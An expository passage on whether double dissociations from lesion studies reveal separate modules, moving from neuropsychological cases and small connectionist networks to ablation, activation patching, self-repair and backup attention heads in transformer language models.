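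The wires in the memory loop are still task-specific in a weak sense, since rehearsal needs them and repetition can do without some of them. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* shows how small the task-specific part can be. Suppose two tasks share all their mechanisms except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component produces a dissociation, which can be arbitrarily extreme. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet nobody thinks that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

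In this case, the argument's premises and its cautious conclusion are all true, because each food needs something that the other does not. The mistake is to infer from this that there are two largely separate systems, as researchers easily do when they draw a box for each task.

Chater's other examples involve no special components. Javelin throwers and shot-putters both use the whole hand, but the two events press on different parts of it, so a blister can prevent someone from doing one but not the other. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. This double dissociation comes entirely from the fallback available for each task. As with other workarounds, subtractivity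 still holds, but the scores no longer show how people normally do the tasks.

Shallice listed several kinds of non-modular system that can produce dissociations, including overlapping processing regions, coupled systems and topographic maps. The visual cortex, for example, contains a topographic map of the visual field. Damage to different places in this map can blind two patients to different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, even though the cortex has no natural boundary between those parts. In this case, it is informative to know where the damage is, but not to divide the cortex into two modules.

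### Small networks and large ones

Psychologists also model the mind with small neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers along weighted connections from an input layer, through a hidden layer, to an output layer. The same units usually help produce many different responses, so a double dissociation in such a network would seriously weaken the inference from double dissociation to separate parts.

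Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight bits, unless the first four bits were all 1s or all 0s, in which case it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They then damaged the trained network in various ways. Cutting one connection caused errors on 0.4% of the rule strings and 50% of the exceptions, and cutting another caused errors on 41.5% of the rule strings and none of the exceptions.

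This passes the strict test, but the network was only about twice the minimum size for the problem, and a few connections strongly influenced the output. Bullinaria and Chater argue that these connections performed no identifiable function of their own. In *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization* (1996), they add that such double dissociations typically do not "scale-up" to larger networks.

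Bullinaria explains why in a later review. An output unit adds up contributions from all the hidden units, and the network gives the right answer as long as this sum, $S$, stays far enough from zero, say beyond 2.2 in either direction. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions are larger than the whole sum, because they partly cancel, so losing one can change the output wildly. With 100 hidden units very few are that large. If the network is big enough, removing connections at random just shrinks every sum by about the same factor:

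$$S \;\rightarrow\; \alpha S, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

An item with a sum of 11 then fails only when $\alpha$ drops below 0.2, while an item with a sum of 4.4 fails when $\alpha$ drops below 0.5. Here $\alpha$ acts as the single resource in the table above, so random damage to a large network cannot make two tasks cross over in the strict sense.

Regular items end up with larger sums because training on one also strengthens others. Bullinaria describes a network that learned to read aloud, in which extra training on "dint" improved performance on "tint", while extra training on "pint" made it worse. Damage therefore removes irregular words first. Such a network can reproduce the errors of surface dyslexia, as in patient KT, but not the loss of non-words in phonological dyslexia, as in patient WB.

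Random damage to a large network would hide even parts that were separate, so we should be careful about what the missing double dissociations imply. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 that serve both. If a lesion removes 20 of the 400 units at random, the chance that it misses all the multiplication units is about 0.3%. Strokes may reveal separate parts better than random damage does if neurons with a common function lie close together in the brain.

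Bullinaria later found an exception to the pattern in large networks. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that a network trained on English past tenses lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones. Bullinaria attributed this to Marchman's training procedure, in which some irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent items also acquire larger sums, so frequency can outweigh regularity.

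Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, the networks lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage. With only one kind of damage, this pattern is another resource artefact. But removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two types of item at different rates, and by combining the right amount of each, Bullinaria obtained a double dissociation that passed the strict test.

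Bullinaria asks whether this example is too contrived to occur in real life, and points out that language links the two factors, because irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless people use them often. The example also shows why it is important to know what kind of damage a researcher has inflicted. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, note that modellers have often assumed that different kinds of damage are equivalent.

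### Concrete and abstract words

The most widely cited network counterexample concerns reading concrete words, such as "rope", and abstract words, such as "role". Patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but 13% of abstract ones. CAV did better than PW on abstract words by 42 percentage points, and PW did better than CAV on concrete words by 31 points, so this is not a simple resource artefact.

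*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network from *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). The network pronounces written words by way of their meanings. It maps letters, through a hidden layer, to 98 units that stand for features of meaning, such as having legs. A group of "clean-up" units then exchanges signals with these feature units, which moves a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. The network then maps the meaning to speech sounds. It learned 40 words, and the concrete ones had more features than the abstract ones.

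Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. A concrete word has many features, so the clean-up units can often recover its meaning when the signal from the letters is poor. An abstract word has few features, so it depends more on the direct connections. Every word uses both pathways, and Plaut describes the network as having no separable components. The specialisation comes from how training divided the work between the pathways, and a diagram of the layers would not show it.

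Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but disputes what it contradicts. The two pathways contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging them should produce opposite dissociations. The disagreement is about whether to call the pathways modules, a word Bullinaria suggests avoiding altogether. This reading seems right. Plaut's network is a counterexample to the idea that each task has its own component, but it does have two parts that differ in what they do, and lesions at two sites revealed that difference.

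According to Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, although damage to each pathway usually produced a different one. Two lesions of the same size in the same pathway could therefore produce opposite deficits, and Plaut warned that this was a problem for studies of single patients.

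Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer, which linked letters directly to features of meaning. They trained ten versions of it on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the features of meaning almost always hurt performance on concrete words more.

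The researchers treat the first result as a double dissociation without modularity. That label is generous, because they counted any copy that performed worse on one kind of word than on the other. They did not require two copies to cross over in the strict sense, and they set no minimum size for the difference. Among 100 random lesions, a few would probably show the unusual pattern by luck. But Plaut's warning still matters, because a clinic that saw many patients and published only the two most striking cases could make the same mistake.

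### Transistors that stop one game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied lesion logic to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in almost identical form, the Atari Video Game System. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so any conclusion from lesions can be checked against how it actually works. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then removed one transistor at a time and recorded whether each game still started.

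Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and Jonas and Kording joke that perhaps there is a "Donkey Kong transistor". If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a perfect double dissociation.

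The processor has no transistor dedicated to a single game. It reads instructions from memory and carries them out one at a time, and the games are different lists of instructions. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers. If a transistor matters to only one of the games, that is probably because the game uses an operation that the others don't use when they start. Many other programs might use the same operation, and Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern would not generalise to other games. In Teuber's terms, the lesions show that Donkey Kong depends on the transistor, but three games are far too few to show that the transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong.

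The chip meets the assumptions of lesion research better than any brain does. Every simulated copy starts out identical, each lesion removes exactly one part, the chip does not reorganise itself afterwards, and it is made of modules. The problem is the choice of tasks, since a whole game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation.

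### Possible explanations and probable ones

Defenders of the double dissociation can accept all these examples as possible explanations and still hold that separate systems are more probable in a given case. Critics would have to show that a single system produces double dissociations fairly often and without careful tuning.

This reply works well against the network that draws loops and spirals, where a shift of a few per cent turns one drawing into the other. It also works well against Bullinaria's exception, which needed a particular balance of word frequencies and two kinds of damage. It is much weaker against Chater's overlapping mechanisms, because tasks often share most of their machinery, and researchers cannot assume that two tasks are mostly separate just because each needs something the other does not.

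Bullinaria and Chater, who are among the critics, also judge rival theories by how well each predicts a double dissociation, and they treat the dissociation as no more authoritative than other data. Researchers therefore need evidence from cases where the rival explanations predict different results.

Researchers can check for a resource artefact by testing patients with different amounts of damage. If one resource explains all their scores, plotting one task against the other should put the patients close to a single rising curve, and the direction of the dissociation should change as the damage gets worse. To check for a frequency effect, researchers can match the regular and irregular words for how often people use them and see whether the dissociation remains. Testing more tasks would show that a supposed Donkey Kong transistor is not specific to that game. Patients' mistakes can also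 count against a diagram that fits their scores, as the flip-flop's mistakes did.

In artificial networks, researchers can also measure how often dissociations appear by chance. Bullinaria and Chater did this with 10,000 networks with completely random weights, comparing their errors on the rule strings and the exceptions. By a standard statistical test, about one of these networks should have shown a difference with a probability below 0.0001, but 85 did. On a different task, such differences were rarer than the test predicted. Researchers therefore have to estimate the probability of a chance dissociation for the particular tasks they use.

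The networks suggest that WB provides more telling evidence than KT. A single network without separate routes can lose irregular words but keep regular ones, so KT's scores are compatible with both kinds of theory. Chater points out that phonological dyslexia, the pattern seen in WB, is a challenge for some of these networks even as a single dissociation.

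## What counts as a lesion in a neural network

Unlike removing brain tissue, lesioning an attention head requires choosing something to put in its place. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, which later layers take as input, so the output must have some value, even if that value is zero. The choice of replacement determines what the lesion tests and can change the measured damage severalfold.

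### What replaces the missing part

Write $o(x)$ for a component's output on input $x$. The common lesions overwrite it with different things:

| Lesion | What replaces $o(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | $0$ | Does the answer depend on the component adding anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[o(x')]$, the average over many inputs $x'$ | Does it depend on how the component's output varies between inputs? |
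| Resample ablation | $o(x')$ for one random input $x'$ | The same, but with an output the component really produces |
| Activation patching | $o(x^*)$ for a chosen input $x^*$ | Does it depend on how the component responds to the difference between $x$ and $x^*$? |
| Cutting an attention edge | $o_i - \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j$ at position $i$ | Does it depend on what position $i$ takes from position $j$ through this head? |

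Zeroing a head's output is the simplest lesion, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant, zeroing the head would make it seem vital, although it carries no information about the prompt. Mean and resample ablation avoid this problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only information that varies across the chosen set of inputs, so the result depends on that set. If all the prompts are in English, a head that detects English will keep its usual output and seem unimportant.

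Activation patching gives the researcher more control. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in", saving a component's activity, and inserting that activity into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. Inserting activity from an Italian version of the sentence would instead show where the model represents the language.

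Patching also works in two directions. Researchers can put activity from a corrupted prompt into a normal run to test whether a component's normal activity is necessary, or put normal activity into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to both words together and raises the logit of "Prize" (the score that the final softmax turns into a probability). Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer, so both are necessary. But in a run on random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" and restoring the head does not, because there is still a random word where "Peace" should be. Only the first kind of patching resembles a lesion, and neuropsychologists have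 no equivalent of the second, which is closer to a transplant.

Cutting an attention edge, as defined in the table, leaves the head's other weights unchanged, whereas masking the edge before the softmax raises them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes another lesion, which keeps every edge but replaces the head's attention weights with uniform ones. If a position can attend to four positions, for example, each gets a weight of 0.25. The head still moves information between positions, but the text no longer affects how heavily each position is weighted. This lesion tests whether the pattern of weights matters, which is closer to what people infer from a heatmap than what removing the whole head would test.

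Researchers can also patch only the connection between two components, a method called path patching. An ordinary patch to one head affects everything downstream. Path patching limits the effect to a single later component, so researchers can use it to tell whether head A acts on the output directly or only through head B.

### One network, two lesions

Comparing two lesions in the same network does not depend on universality, because a researcher can remove one head, test both tasks, restore the original network exactly, and then remove another head. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine scientists who could record and change any activity in a brain with limitless precision. They point out that researchers who study artificial networks are often already in this position, limited only by the available computing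 power.

Universality becomes a problem again when someone generalises from one trained network to others. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, observe that a network's behaviour depends partly on its random initial weights and the order of its training data. They argue that these factors should matter more on inputs unlike any in training, because the network has not learned how to respond to them. They studied text with words removed, but a lesion inside a network can also create unfamiliar conditions, so we expect its effects to vary more between training runs than ordinary test scores do.

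Different models sometimes share an organisation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models from different families whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. The models seem to perform the same function in different places: these neurons were in layer 18 in the Llama model, for example, and in layers 28 and 33 in the Gemma model. A double dissociation between two numbered heads in one model is therefore a finding about that model, and a researcher who wants to generalise it has to look for corresponding heads in other models.

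### Self-repair

Subtractivity, the assumption that a lesion removes components without adding new ones or changing how the rest work, holds only in part. A lesioned network gains no new components because its other learned parameters stay fixed and it does no learning before the test, whereas a patient may have had months to recover. But later components receive different inputs after the lesion, and their outputs often change in ways that partly make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

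In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate when one layer is removed, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also harm later layers that rely on it.

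To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward stages, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where that effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

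Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, which rules out dropout as a general explanation.

Those experiments removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and tested the models on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair after removing many of the heads in later layers. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

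Part of the compensation came from rescaling rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left, including other contributions that favour the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this explains perhaps 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on the kind of lesion. For the tokens to which one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most, they found that the rescaling magnified the rest of the stream on about 91% after resample ablation and on all of them after zeroing.

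Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues proposed one in October 2026. Instead of deleting the neurons that carried the true-or-false verdict, they changed them by degrees. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ a neuron kept its normal value. At $\lambda = -1$ it took its value from a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and at $\lambda = 0$ it sat halfway between. If a backup switches on only when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay level and then jump. If it has been opposing the neuron all along, its contribution should follow a straight line:

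$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Here $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct verdict, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of that support that does not depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means the component gives more support as the neuron's signal weakens. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at held-out doses, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

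On this account, some components were already counteracting the neuron before the lesion, and removing its signal releases them, so no dormant components need to become active. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words about truth, so the proportion of components with negative slopes may differ elsewhere. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But their lesion replaces a signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream, so both figures may be right.

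Whichever explanation is correct, the damaged network's score does not equal the intact score minus the missing part's contribution. But if compensation is an opposition already present in the intact network, researchers could in principle measure it before the lesion and allow for it.

### Damage caused by the replacement

A lesion can also impair a network's performance for reasons unrelated to the information it removes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information that later layers need, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information through the replacement value. That value may be one that a different input would produce, or it may conflict with the rest of the network's activity and put later layers in a state that never arose in training.

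To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction when $a$ replaces the component's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average damage of its possible values, and none of those values does less than $a^*$. Any extra damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must therefore come from the value that the researcher put in.

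One experiment compared ways of ablating components of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the least damaging constant did 33.0% as much damage as replacing it with its mean (mean ablation), 17.7% as much as replacing it with its value on another input (resample ablation), and 11.1% as much as replacing it with zero. So about eight-ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

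The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues helps to explain how this happens. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on two matched statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one, then replacing its value with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far past the midpoint as the false statement's value. If the values for another pair are 2.1 and 1.9, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −20. The same operation produces a lesion ten times as large for the second pair, and neither lesion is neutral. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not for every pair.

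Unequal lesion severity is a particular problem for a double dissociation. If zeroing a head is a mild lesion on the task 1 prompts and a severe one on the task 2 prompts, the head will seem to specialise in task 2.

Hase and colleagues found a similar problem with deleting words from the input. They trained classifiers from ten random starting points and removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways. On one dataset of film-review sentiment, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing the words with a special mask token. Blocking all attention to the removed words was one of the two least disruptive methods. This is mildly encouraging for lesions of attention edges, although the method cut every edge to those words at once.

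Including damaged inputs in training improved performance with missing words by up to 22.9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. But someone studying how an existing model works cannot use this remedy, because it produces a different model.

Activation patching uses only values that the component really produces, but it can still create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example in which a network represents a category by two numbers and its normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are two states on the edge of the disc. Combining the first number of $(r, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre, even though each number occurs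 in a normal state.

Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods of intervention. They call a departure harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. The worst case is a hidden pathway that produces exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted, since the experiment then appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to detect because, in a real network, nobody has independent knowledge of which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

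### Parts that look useless one at a time

Suppose two heads each supply the right answer, and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. A researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoring either head in a corrupted run brings back the answer, so patching in this direction finds both. If the model needs both heads together, removing either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

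Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, showed how patching and ablation can disagree in a simplified network whose components' contributions add up. Let $\alpha_i$ be the activity of component $i$ (not an attention weight) and $\beta_i$ its influence on the model's score. Patching the component from prompt A into prompt B changes the score by $\beta_i[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)]$, while deleting it on prompt B changes the score by $-\beta_i \alpha_i(B)$. Patching therefore measures how the component's contribution differs between the two prompts, while ablation measures its contribution on prompt B alone.

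In the smallest version of Khemais's example, the model outputs yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Each of two components contributes 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either component on B leaves a score of −0.5, which doesn't change the answer. Khemais says that patching overstates a component's importance here and ablation understates it. The results look like self-repair, although neither component compensates for the other.

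The effects of lesioning real components do not simply add up. Across 39 sets of lesions in small trained transformers, Khemais found that the simplified model predicted the outcome less well when the components interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83).

Researchers found early on that attention heads can be redundant. In 2019, Michel and colleagues zeroed each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT in turn. That year, Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch that the model learned during training, with a penalty that favored using fewer heads. Kadem and Zheng report that most heads could be removed without a catastrophic loss of performance. If removing a head has little effect, the head may be idle, or another head may perform the same function. Removing heads one at a time cannot distinguish these possibilities. Removing many together is more informative, because if a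 head is still dispensable after the others are gone, it is less likely that one of them was compensating for it.

The best-studied case of redundancy is in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. Three heads called name movers help write the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a margin of 2.57 between the logits of the right and wrong names in the intact model. Removing all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28, or about 11%. Other researchers had already identified eight backup heads for this task. Removing these along with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

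Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each part only in the intact model. They therefore measured how much the effect of removing a head grows once the name movers have gone:

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $u$ is the head, $S$ is the set of name movers and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head on this measure 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67%. When the researchers replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads and not to damage in general.

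Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that the heads labelled "backup" behave quite differently from one another. Four of the eight resemble name movers, and three of these four had about the same effect on the margin whether or not the name movers were working. Among the others, one head's contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and another went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Gong and colleagues counted any change in the model's output, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the preference for the right name, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

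Vaidyanathan and colleagues also replaced the activity of groups of heads with activity from prompts containing other names. Doing this to the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task lowered the margin by 4.75, but doing it to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is damaged. A second lesion can therefore raise the margin, which can't be predicted by adding up the effects of single lesions.

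The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a standard way to divide credit among parts that interact. Kadem and Zheng describe its use for dividing credit among the features of an input, and the same calculation works for components. Imagine removing all $n$ components one after another and noting how far performance falls when component $i$ goes. Its Shapley value is the average fall over every possible order:

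$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ v(R_{\pi,i}) - v(R_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) \big],$$

where $v(R)$ is performance after removing the set $R$, and $R_{\pi,i}$ is the set already removed when component $i$'s turn comes in order $\pi$. With two redundant heads, whichever goes first costs nothing and whichever goes second costs everything, so each gets half the credit instead of none.

Two heads that the model needs together also get half the credit each, because lesioning whichever comes first causes the whole drop in score and lesioning the other causes no further drop. Shapley values would therefore identify the heads that matter but not show whether they are substitutes or are needed together. The separate results of single and double lesions do show this. An exact calculation also needs the score for every combination of lesions, and 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ combinations,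 so researchers would have to sample lesion orders or lesion heads in groups.

Backups could produce a false double dissociation. Suppose two tasks both use heads P and Q. P has a backup that works only for task 1, and Q has a backup that works only for task 2. Removing P then impairs only task 2, and removing Q impairs only task 1, although the intact model uses both heads for both tasks. Chater's example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit has the same structure, with a different fallback for each activity.

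In a network, researchers can check whether backup heads compensate for a removed head by removing the backups too, or by holding them at their normal outputs while removing the main head. Gong and colleagues used the second method on the heads their measure had identified, and the margin for the right name fell sharply. Holding every later component fixed would go too far, because it would leave only the head's direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct ones.

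## Double dissociations found by lesioning language models

The clearest double dissociation in a language model so far concerns copying. When a model reaches a token that has already appeared in its prompt, some of its attention heads, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed it the first time and raise that token's probability. They can copy any string, including nonsense. But copying one token at a time is a poor way to translate, because a word and its translation usually consist of different tokens, and often different numbers of them.

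Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy whole words. They took the idea from the two-route account of human reading, particularly from deep dyslexia, in which patients lose access to a word's letters and sounds but keep its meaning. One such patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". If a model has two similar routes, then without the heads that copy single tokens it should still be able to reproduce a text's meaning, but not its exact words.

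### Finding the heads and seeing where they attend

Feucht and colleagues found both kinds of head by activation patching. Take the word "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers wrote a prompt of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens and stopped after "w". In a corrupted version they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy from. They took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. A head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax":

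$$\mathrm{concept}(h) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt},\, h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted prompt})\big].$$

$c_2$ is the second token of the word or name $c$, and the average is over 1,024 words and names. The patched position is two tokens before "ax". A head that carried only the next token would supply "w", which the prompt already contains, so a head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying the whole word. For the token copying score, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

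A head might also copy several tokens at once without treating them as a word. Feucht and colleagues checked this by measuring the effect on random tokens two places ahead. In each of the four models they studied, the largest effect on random tokens was at most a third of the largest effect for real names.

The concept and token scores were high in mostly different heads. Across heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in the fourth. Heads with high concept scores were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while heads with high token scores were more scattered and more often in late layers.

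Neither score uses attention weights, so the researchers could separately examine where each kind of head attends. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". That makes sense if concept heads carry whole words, because models tend to store information about a word at its last token.

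To measure this across all heads, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector it applies to, then rescaled the results to sum to 1:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_m \alpha_{im}\,\lVert v_m\rVert}.$$

This correction discounts attention to positions with little content to pass on, such as the marker at the start of a text. In Llama-2-7b, heads' token copying scores correlated at 0.63 with their corrected attention to the next token, and their concept copying scores correlated at 0.44 with their corrected attention to the last token of the coming word. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a linear fit, attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying scores and 19% of the variation in concept copying scores, both of which are causal measures.

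So attention gives limited information about what a head copies. Feucht and colleagues found significant correlations in all four models, though they describe the scatterplots as quite noisy. Some heads also attended in both ways. For example, the head with the third-highest token score in Llama-2-7b gave attention to "ane" as well. A correlation across heads, on prompts built to separate the two kinds of copying, does not show that any particular attention edge mattered on any particular text.

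### What each lesion removed

For the lesion experiment, Feucht and colleagues gave each model a list of ten words and a second, matching list that broke off before its last item. Depending on the task, the second list held English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In a nonsense version, both lists held the same random tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top heads in each ranking with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. For Llama-2-7b the results were as follows:

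| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | impaired | spared |
| Copying nonsense | spared | impaired |
| Copying English words | spared | spared |
| Capitalising English words | spared | spared |

The top two rows pass the strict test for a double dissociation. Removing the concept heads impaired translation more than removing the token heads did, and the reverse was true for copying nonsense. The researchers removed equal numbers of heads from each ranking, which does not guarantee equal damage. But unequal damage to one shared resource could not produce this crossover unless more of that resource sometimes worsened performance.

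The damage to copying nonsense is the less surprising half of the result, because Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads for raising the probability of the next random token, which is almost the same task. They chose the concept heads on prompts that required copying a name, with no translation involved, so the damage to translation and antonyms was a real prediction.

Many words in the translation task consist of several tokens, so the lesions could still be separating long words from short ones. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with word length held constant. When each French word was a single token, removing the concept heads harmed translation less, which suggests that token heads can help with such words. The separation was weaker but still visible, and it was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

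The remaining explanation is Chater's, that the tasks share most of their machinery. The lesions show that translation and copying nonsense each need something the other does not, but not how much else the tasks have in common. The gap in performance between the two kinds of task was largest when the researchers removed about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, and the rest of the network may serve both.

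The third row of the table is just as important for interpreting lesions. Llama-2-7b still copied English words well when either its concept heads or its token heads were removed. Unless the intact model has another, undiscovered route, it normally uses at least one of these sets, even though it can do without either. Human readers can likewise read MINT by either of two routes. A researcher who tested only English copying would have missed both sets of heads.

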